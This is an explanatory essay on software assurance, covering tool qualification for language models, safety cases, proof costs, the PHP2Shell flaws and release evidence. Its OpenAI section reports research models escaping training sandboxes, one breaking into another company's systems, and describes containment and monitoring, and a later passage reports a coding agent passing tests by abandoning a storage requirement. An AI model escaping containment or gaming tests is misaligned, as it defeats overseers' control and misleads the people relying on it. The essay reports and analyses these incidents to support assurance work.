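ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, classifies tools by two criteria. *Tool impact* is whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it could do neither, the tool needs no qualification. *Tool error detection* is how likely somebody is to prevent or notice the tool's error.

| If the tool could have an impact, confidence that its mistakes would be prevented or noticed is | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
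| --- | --- | --- |
| High | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Medium | TCL2 | Needed |
| Low or unknown | TCL3 | Needed, with stricter methods for the most critical functions |

Unlike DO-330, the car standard, ISO 26262, doesn't put a tool that can insert errors in a stricter class than one that can miss them. It treats both as having an impact, then classifies the tool by how likely later checks are to catch its errors. A code generator may therefore need no qualification if its output is thoroughly tested, while an analyser needs it if nobody checks its clean reports.

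To qualify a tool, a developer can point to its record in earlier projects, evaluate how its makers developed it, test it against its requirements, or show that its makers followed a safety standard. A record from earlier projects counts only for the same version of the tool under comparable conditions.

### A language model in three roles

These rules depend on what a tool's output is used for, not on whether the tool contains a neural network. The same language model may therefore need strict qualification in one role and none in another.

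| Role of the model | What it could do wrong | What needs qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes code that people then verify as usual | Insert an error | Any tool that replaces part of the human verification |
| Writes a proof that a proof checker checks | Supply an invalid proof | The proof checker |
| Replaces a human review | Fail to detect an error | The model |

A model that writes code could insert an error, so it falls in the strictest class of tools unless somebody verifies the code. If the code is fully verified, the model has the same status as a new programmer and needs no qualification. Otherwise, the model would have to be qualified to TQL-1 before it could be used for level A software. The model's developer would have to show, much as for the aircraft software itself, how each part of the tool follows from a requirement, which no one can do for billions of parameters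 set by training.

If the model writes a proof and a checker verifies it, only the checker needs qualification. The developer still has to show that the theorem expresses the requirement and that its assumptions hold. If the model also wrote the theorem, somebody else must check the theorem.

Replacing a review seems to be the easiest use to qualify, because a tool that can miss errors but not introduce them may need only TQL-5. At that level, the developer states what the tool must do in use and tests that it does so. For a conventional analyser, the requirement might be to report every array index that can go out of range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4 of 1,266 errors in Li and Song's test, so it would fail a comparable requirement. A requirement to catch 99% of such errors would be easier to meet, but the developer would then have to justify missing the other 1%.

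The standard requires only equivalent confidence, so a model that missed no more errors than the reviewers it replaced would seem to serve the standard's purpose. Showing this would require measuring the model and the reviewers on the same kind of code. The FAA's circular allows other ways to show compliance, so an applicant could offer such a measurement, but would have to persuade the FAA that it was enough.

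### Why new model versions are a problem

If a verification tool qualified under the older standard DO-178B changes, or the environment it runs in changes, the FAA circular also requires the developer to analyse the effect and then reverify or requalify the tool.

Rechecking a new version of an ordinary analyser can be quick. If the new version changes only how it handles division, an engineer can compare the source code of the two versions and rerun the tests that involve division. A new version of a language model may differ in every parameter, and nobody can tell from the differences which abilities have changed, so the developer would have to repeat all the tests.

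A new prompt or setting could also require new tests, even if the model stays the same. If the model runs on another company's servers, it may change without the developer knowing.

A developer can avoid some of this by keeping a copy of one model and fixing all its settings. The tool then stays stable, but the team is left with an old model while newer ones miss fewer errors. If the model instead writes proofs for a qualified checker to check, the team avoids the problem altogether and can switch models every week, as long as it keeps the same checker.

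Aviation authorities have recently focused on AI that runs in aviation systems. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. A model that only helps engineers write or check conventional code is a development tool, so the ordinary rules for tools apply to it. The FAA's distinction is still useful for such tools, because an authority can at least test a model that stays the same.

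### Claims, arguments and evidence

Tool qualification is about whether one piece of evidence is trustworthy. Somebody still has to decide whether all the evidence together is enough. In many industries they do this with a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case has three kinds of parts:

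- A *claim* is a statement about the system, such as "the installed program never reads outside its table".
- *Evidence* is something people can inspect, such as a proof, a test record or a review.
- An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, establishes the claim.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter form of safety case in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want the argument to be mainly deductive, meaning that the main claim must be true if all the smaller claims are. Any remaining doubt, which they call a *defeater*, is then about a particular smaller claim or its evidence, where people can examine it.

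Here is a case for the claim that the installed table program never reads outside its ten-entry table:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The source code uses only indexes 0 to 9 | A proof that a checker has accepted | The checker has a fault | Run a second, separately written checker |
| The machine code does what the source code says | Tests of the machine code | The compiler turned `i < n` into `i ≤ n` | Put a large number just after the table and check that it never reaches `sum` |
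| The installed program comes from the source code in the proof | The installation record | Somebody installed the rare-error variant | Rebuild the program and compare the two files |
| The table has room for ten entries | The line that defines the table | A later version shortens it to nine | Make the build fail if the table is smaller than the limit |
| Nothing else changes the program's variables | The program has one thread and its own memory | A memory fault changes one bit | Use error-correcting memory, or accept the risk |

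If the five smaller claims are true, the main claim follows. A proof alone would support only the first.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a log in which the program reads `table[1000002]`. An *undercutting* defeater removes the reason for believing a claim without showing that the claim is false. For instance, if the checker has a fault, its proof is no longer good evidence that the program is correct, though the program may still be correct.

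*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to handle a defeater. The team can show that it is wrong, change the system or the case to reduce its effect, or record it as a *residual doubt*, a risk that anyone who accepts the case also accepts. For the table program, the memory fault could be a residual doubt. The chance of a bit changing at the wrong moment is small, and a team adding up holiday expenses would probably accept that risk.

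The case covers only memory reads. If the table held ten doses of a drug, a wrong total could kill a patient even though the program never read outside the table. To support a claim that the program is safe for that use, the case would need another branch about `sum`, with its own proof and defeaters.

### How much evidence is enough

Assurance 2.0 does not set a threshold for how strong the evidence must be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Bloomfield and Rushby leave this to the people who know the system and its risks.

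One measure they discuss goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. It compares how probable a claim C is with and without the evidence E:

weight = log (P(C | E) / P(C)).

The tool from the earlier example flags 90% of faulty programs and 10% of clean ones. If 30% of programs are faulty, a report of no errors raises the chance that a program is clean from 70% to about 95.5%, a ratio of 1.36. If 90% are faulty, the same report raises it from 10% to 50%, a ratio of 5. A threshold on the weight of the evidence alone would be a poor rule, because the evidence has more weight in the second case even though the program is still as likely to be faulty as clean.

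This fits the view that no single attribute or measurement can capture confidence, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) draws from Bloomfield and Rushby's later work.

### The criticism that safety cases invite confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system. They start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for supporting evidence, so they can easily overlook evidence against that conclusion.

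In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

Assurance 2.0 responds by making the search for defeaters part of the work. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* describes doing this with counterclaims and entire *counter-cases*, which argue for the opposite conclusion. For the table program, one engineer's job would be to argue that the installed program can read outside its table. This would give them a reason to look for odd conditions in the code and check which version was installed.

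A list of common defeaters can help with this search. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) sorts them into seven broad categories because people otherwise search unsystematically. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists the possibility that personal bias has affected the case as one of the doubts to address.

These methods make it harder to ignore a doubt that somebody has raised, but they can't guarantee that anyone will raise the right one. A colleague who also wants the release may write a half-hearted counter-case. It would probably be better to give the job to someone who gains nothing from the release, and to record the objections that the team dismissed.

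### OpenAI's steps towards safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards.) OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

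The company was still working on a framework for these practices. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards from training to release. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage, and the review assesses both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The main safeguards differ by stage:

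| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, with access to the internet and the company's source code | Alignment (training the model to behave as intended), automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | The public and other organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation of misuse |

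A safety case built on these safeguards would rest on tests, monitoring records and barriers, with no proof of what a model will do. Before staff use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether it gets around security limits and replays records of earlier programming work to see how it behaves. Outside testers also examine the company's most capable models before public release. During research, OpenAI has its strongest models keep trying to break out of the isolated environment. These are all searches for failures, so they have the same limits as red-teaming.

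OpenAI uses containment as well as alignment to prevent harm during research. It puts three barriers around its training runs: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine, and a network boundary that blocks the internet. Several barriers add little if they share a weakness, as with models that review the same code. In July 2026, before OpenAI strengthened this system, a research model escaped through an internal service for fetching software packages and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

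In a second incident, on September 20, an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. A safety case for training would need to claim that a model in training can't reach the internet and that staff would stop an escape quickly. The incident rebutted the first claim and cast doubt on the second. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it 3 minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours.

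OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking. Its system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. A halt order stops the model's output within 35 seconds, not counting the time it takes to notice the problem. A claim about how long an escaped model could act would also need a measured detection time, including for models that try to hide their actions.

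OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors, who have less reason to share the company's hopes for a release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors inside the company can look for defeaters that they could not find from outside, such as a training run that nobody monitors.

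## Which evidence should be required before release

Aviation and car makers have standards that lay down how much evidence a program needs before anyone may use it. Most other software has no such standard, so each team has to decide for itself when to release. A reasonable rule has four parts:

1. A confirmed bug can be enough to block a release.
2. A clean report from a bug finder, or a model's approval, doesn't by itself support a claim that the program has no errors.
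3. A proof supports a release only for the property it proves and the code it covers.
4. The more harm a failure could do, and the harder that harm is to undo, the stronger the evidence must be.

A bug is confirmed when somebody has reproduced it. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the security team for the programming language PHP gives no verdict on a report until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce the bug. A confirmed bug can be a reason to block a release, but it isn't always, because some confirmed bugs are trivial and the version people already use may have the same bug.

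The second part limits what a team may claim but doesn't forbid the release. A team can release a program after a search that found nothing, as long as it claims only that the search found nothing. Under the third part, for example, a proof about the indexes in the table program is no reason to trust `sum`.

The fourth part mentions undoing the harm because teams also learn about bugs from failures. A team that discovers a bug through a wrong report that wastes an hour of a manager's time can fix it with little harm done, but if the first failure kills somebody, the team learns about the bug too late.

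### Three programs

The rule requires different evidence for a script that emails a weekly sales table to managers, a browser component that reads image files, and the code that moves an aircraft's rudder.

| | Report script | File parser in a browser | Flight-control code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the input | The company | Anyone on the internet | Pilots and sensors |
| Worst likely harm | A bad decision based on a wrong total | An attacker takes over users' computers | A crash |
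| Can people undo the harm? | Usually | Partly, since stolen data stays stolen | No |
| Can the developer replace a faulty version quickly? | Yes, in minutes | Yes, in days | Not during a flight |
| Evidence to require | A few tests and a review by a person or a model | A proof of memory safety or strong containment, plus fuzzing and model searches | Proofs that run-time errors are absent, tests against every requirement, and tests on the real hardware |

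The script belongs in the first column only if the worst it can do is print a wrong number. If it can also change the sales database, a bug could destroy records. The easiest remedy is to give the script read-only access, which takes less work than proving that it never writes to the database.

For the file parser, the number of clean test runs matters less, because attackers choose the files. A parser proved memory-safe could still show the wrong colours, but the developer can fix that bug after release. Flight-control code also needs evidence that its output is correct.

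### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose a search finds nothing in a program and leaves a 4.5% chance that it contains a serious fault, as in the earlier example. A proof that rules out the fault would cost $50,000. If the fault would cause a loss of $100,000, the expected loss without the proof is

0.045 × $100,000 = $4,500,

so the proof isn't worth its price. If the loss would be $100 million, the expected loss is $4.5 million, and the proof is a bargain. The two options are equal when the loss is $50,000 / 0.045, or about $1.1 million.

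The 4.5% chance applies if 30% of the team's programs are faulty to begin with. If 90% were faulty, the chance would be 50%, and for an unusually careful team it might be 0.5%.

| Loss if the fault occurs | Expected loss at 0.5% | At 4.5% | At 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | $500 | $4,500 | $50,000 |
| $1 million | $5,000 | $45,000 | $500,000 |
| $100 million | $500,000 | $4.5 million | $50 million |

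For the $100 million loss, the proof is worth buying in every column, and it would remain so unless the chance fell below 0.05%. For the $100,000 loss, the proof at best breaks even. A rough estimate of the chance is enough to decide these two cases. For the $1 million loss, however, the answer changes between 4.5% and 5%, and no team knows its error rate that precisely.

In the middle case, the team may do better to measure the chance first. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 8%, which averages 4.5%. Without more information, the team should skip the proof and accept an expected loss of $45,000. If it knew the right figure, it would skip the proof at 1% (an expected loss of $10,000) and buy it at 8% (a cost of $50,000), for an average of $30,000. Knowing the figure is therefore worth up to $15,000, which the team could spend on planting known errors and counting how many its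 tools catch.

The calculation assumes that the fault, if it exists, will certainly cause the loss, and that the proof removes the whole risk. It also treats a 4.5% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $4.5 million. A company that could survive losing $4.5 million but not $100 million has reason to spend more than the expected loss on preventing the larger one. The calculation also counts losses only in dollars, which are a poor measure of deaths.

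### What a proof costs, and who pays

The usual objection to requiring proofs is that they cost far more than $50,000. Kleppmann's example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. As of 2009, proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a person-day for each line of code. He concludes that for most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them.

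Larger programs may be worse than proportionally harder. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines two studies to estimate that the effort grows with the square of the program's size. Taking seL4 as 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, a program with n lines would need

20 × (n / 10,000)<sup>2</sup> person-years.

By this estimate, proving a 100,000-line program correct would take 2,000 person-years, and proving Linux correct, at about 40 million lines, would take 320 million. If a person-year costs $200,000, the $50,000 in the calculation above buys three months of work, enough for a program of about 1,100 lines. Because the effort grows with the square of the program's length, if AI made the work a hundred times faster, the same money would cover a program only ten times as long.

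The estimate is based mostly on one project, seL4, whose proof covers much more than the absence of crashes. The essay predicted that AI would speed up the work by 3 to 10 times over the next few years, and suggested zlib, SQLite and libcurl as realistic targets. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about 123 libraries, many of them written by one model in a single project, suggest that the effort required has fallen faster than that for narrow properties. For proving that a large program meets a full description of what it should do, the old estimate may still be closer.

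Kleppmann expected this fall in cost, and argues that AI will make formal verification common. The verification company Galois makes a more urgent case in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, citing the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois argues that attackers will soon search just as well and need only one bug, so defenders have to prove that whole classes of bugs are absent. This is a good argument for proofs about critical components such as access control. But a proof covers only the properties it establishes and the code inside its boundary, so Galois overstates the case when it calls a proof of correctness "the last patch you need".

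A proof must also still hold after the program changes. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents kept optimising lean-zip, the verified compression program, while Lean rechecked the proof after every change. At least for this program, the proof let the agents try risky changes without a person inspecting each one. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, though other libraries were faster than both.

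Lorica still advises most teams to use formal methods to find bugs first, then gradually add proofs of important properties. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude apply formal tools to a software development kit and reported that a few prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. This work is useful, but it doesn't prove anything about the rest of the kit.

A developer may skip even a cheap proof because, as Kleppmann points out, users bear most of the cost of bugs. In the $100 million example, suppose the developer would have to pay only $500,000 of the loss. Its own expected loss is then $22,500, so it saves money by skipping a proof that would have saved its users millions. A release rule should therefore count the harm to everybody. Developers of free software may also have no money for proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that outside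 funders pay for proofs about small, widely used libraries.

They would also need a plan to get people to use the result. According to the essay, miTLS, a verified program for encrypted connections that took ten years to develop, has been used far less than the unverified OpenSSL. One reason is that developers would have to rewrite parts of their applications to switch.

### Narrow proofs and fallible reviewers

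How much a proof reduces the real risk depends on the property it covers, which bears on another objection, that proofs are too narrow to matter much. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts memory-safety bugs at 70% of all security vulnerabilities. If a proof of memory safety removed 70% of the risk in the calculation above, it would be worth $3.15 million when the loss is $100 million, so narrowness wouldn't change the decision. With a loss of $1.5 million, removing all the risk would be worth $67,500, but removing 70% of it would be worth only $47,250, which is less than the proof costs.

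Tests, too, cover only some of the properties that matter. Lorica mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by abandoning the requirement to store data, and still passed every test. Whichever kind of evidence is narrow, it is sensible to list the properties that matter and check which ones have no evidence.

Human review is not sound either, so the rule gives a person's approval the same weight as a model's. Either approval is enough for the report script, because little can go wrong there. The parser needs other evidence in addition to review.

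Reviewers must still make the decisions that no checker can, such as whether a specification covers the right property or whether a reported bug matters. Between July 1 and late October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI tools helped sort the reports, but a person made every decision.

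### PHP2Shell and the cost of waiting

Requiring more evidence delays a release, and in the meantime people keep using the old version with any vulnerabilities it has. PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that became public in October 2026, shows how harmful waiting can be. *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* (Bar, 2026) reports that PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known.

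Under certain conditions, both flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In the first, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment left internal data half-finished, and PHP later treated that data as valid. In the second, a fatal error left PHP with the address of memory from an earlier request, and a later request could use that memory.

The first signs came two years earlier, in 2024, when a developer fixing a finding from PHP's first outside security audit in years noticed the memory-limit problem. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why nobody fixed it then. The security team had several possible fixes, but each one would break existing programs, create new ways to overload a server, or require changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus,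 feared choosing wrongly, and knew of no way to exploit the problem. Work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls a "structural failure".

The team relied partly on the fact that nobody had found a way to exploit the problem in 2024. This was weak evidence that no way existed, because only a few developers knew this part of PHP well and they were busy. So many websites use PHP that even a small chance of an exploit justified a decision.

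In 2026, better searches found an exploitable fault in PHP. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30 under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On August 11 it reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. On August 24 the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it. The researchers had used AI, according to *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026).

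The fix still took ten weeks. Volker Dusch, a security engineer who worked on it, explains some of the reasons in Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. The PHP project publishes source code, and distributors such as Debian and Red Hat turn it into the packages that people install, so all of them had to prepare. The team also helped firewall companies write rules to protect sites until their owners installed the patch. The same mistake could also occur in many places in PHP's code, and Dusch said that missing one would be a problem.

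The plan was to keep the flaws secret until the distributors were ready, but it broke down two days before the planned release date:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| October 17 | Somebody tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| October 20 | The flaws' identification numbers start circulating online |
| October 21 | A distributor publishes the fix more than six hours early, and PHP then releases it, a day ahead of plan |
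| October 23 | PHP announces a third, related flaw and leaves it for a routine release |
| October 25 | Researchers discover a campaign that has taken over 25 servers |
| November 19 | PHP fixes 17 more flaws, including one that the October patch had only partly fixed |

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, which helped others develop their own. On the day of the release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent that day working out whether they used PHP and how to get the fix.

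Chainguard was the distributor that published early. The Foundation objected that attackers could study Chainguard's fix while everybody else was still waiting. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified the decision, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. Amazon's evidence, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *PHP2Shell*, partly supports Lorenc because it shows attempted attacks before the release. However, Amazon couldn't tell whether any of them would have worked on a real system.

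Successful attacks followed, though fewer than many had feared. The security firm GreyNoise had counted at least six by October 29, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). The campaign against 25 servers reached systems affiliated with the US government, and Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reports signs that the attackers had used AI tools. The damage may have been limited because the attack depends on how a server arranges its requests, which is hard to control on a busy website.

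In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the response was an overreaction. The small number of known attacks doesn't show that it was, because the patches, firewall rules and shutdowns may have prevented others. The danger also isn't over, because about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch, according to a Cisco Talos estimate cited by Greig.

The October patch was incomplete, as Dusch had feared. Bar lists a flaw among November's 17 that remained because the team hadn't fully fixed the second of October's two holes. Releasing the patch was still right, because a patch should be compared with the version it replaces, and that version had two confirmed holes that attackers were trying to use. If the team had waited for a proof that no such mistakes remained anywhere in PHP, every website using that version would have kept both holes in the meantime.

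The PHP team treated the third flaw differently. An attacker could use it only on a site with an unlikely combination of settings, and site owners could protect themselves by switching off one feature. The team published this workaround on October 23 and released the fix with the others on November 19. The flaw was then rated "critical", but Wiz had seen no attacks using any of the flaws fixed in November, so the wait seems to have been reasonable.

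The rule therefore needs to count the harm from delay as well as the harm from release. For a new program, delay usually means losing some convenience or income. For a security patch, each week of checking gives attackers another week to exploit the flaw, so a team may have to release on weaker evidence and continue checking afterwards. Once the emergency is over, a sound tool would be a good way to check for PHP's repeated mistake, since it would have to account for every place where the mistake could occur.

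### Containment instead of proof

A team can also reduce the evidence it needs by limiting what a faulty program can do. For the table program, one extra line inside the loop is enough:

```
if i < 0 or i > 9 then stop
```

This *runtime check* goes just before the program reads the table. In the rare-error variant, the input 1,000,003 now makes the program stop instead of reading outside the table. The check prevents such reads whatever n is, so nobody has to prove anything about n. The program still fails on that input, which is acceptable for a report script but not for flight-control code, which must keep running while the aircraft is in the air.

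*Memory-safe languages* add such checks automatically or reject code that might need them. The PHP2Shell flaws were memory errors in PHP's C code, so a safe language would probably have prevented attackers from using them to run code. But it wouldn't prevent every flaw. In one of the November flaws, PHP could leave a half-written session file behind and later build objects from its contents. An attacker who controlled the contents might get the website's own code to do something harmful, and none of this requires a memory error.

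A *sandbox* limits a program's access to the rest of the computer. A browser can run its file parser in a separate process that can't open the user's files or use the network, so an attacker who takes over the parser needs a second flaw to get out. In the 25-server campaign, PHP2Shell let the attackers run commands on firewalls but didn't give them full control, so they combined it with a second flaw, in Linux.

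Suppose a sandbox in the invented example costs $10,000 and cuts the loss from $100 million to $500,000. The expected loss falls to $22,500, and a $50,000 proof about the program is no longer worth buying. But if attackers can escape from the sandbox 1% of the time, the expected loss rises to about $67,000, and the proof is worth buying again. The team might do better to spend the money on a proof about the sandbox, since one sandbox can protect many programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* includes Firecracker (50,000 lines of code) and KVM (150,000 lines) among its candidates for verification. Both isolate customers' programs from one another on cloud servers.

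*Staged release* means giving a new version to a few users first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If 10,000 people each use the program once without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 uses in 10,000. Staged release protects well against common faults but does little against an attacker, who can wait until everybody has the new version. It also does not justify exposing the first users to irreversible harm.

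### What an honest release note would disclose

A user can apply the rule only if the developer says what evidence it has. Here is what a release note for the browser's file parser might contain, with invented details:

| Subject | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Version | Parser 4.2, built for x86 processors |
| Proved | No file of up to 64 MB makes the image decoder read or write outside its memory |
| Not covered by the proof | The code that reads captions and dates; versions for other processors |
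| Assumptions | The program has one thread, and the processor behaves as the proof describes |
| Checking | Two separately written checkers accept the proof and run again after every change |
| Searches | Two weeks of fuzzing found no new crashes; the same fuzzer found 46 of 50 planted errors |
| Model review | One model raised two objections, and the team fixed both |
| Known faults | Some old files appear in the wrong colours; a fix will follow in version 4.3 |
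| Containment | The parser runs in a sandbox without network access; nobody has proved the sandbox correct |

"Formally verified and extensively tested by AI" would be shorter and might be technically true, but users couldn't tell from it that the proof leaves out the code for captions. The description of libcrux as "formally verified" had the same problem. The entry on planted errors matters because users can't judge from two weeks of fuzzing alone how much the fuzzer misses, and knowing that it found 46 of 50 planted errors gives them some idea.

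PHP's notice about the third flaw was a good example of disclosing a known fault. It described the settings that made a site vulnerable, gave a temporary remedy and explained when the fix would come, so site owners could judge their own risk.

A detailed note also helps attackers by showing them which parts have no proof, though for open-source software they could learn this from the code and build settings. However, a developer may reasonably withhold details of an unpatched vulnerability until a fix is ready, provided it doesn't meanwhile tell users that the program has no known faults.
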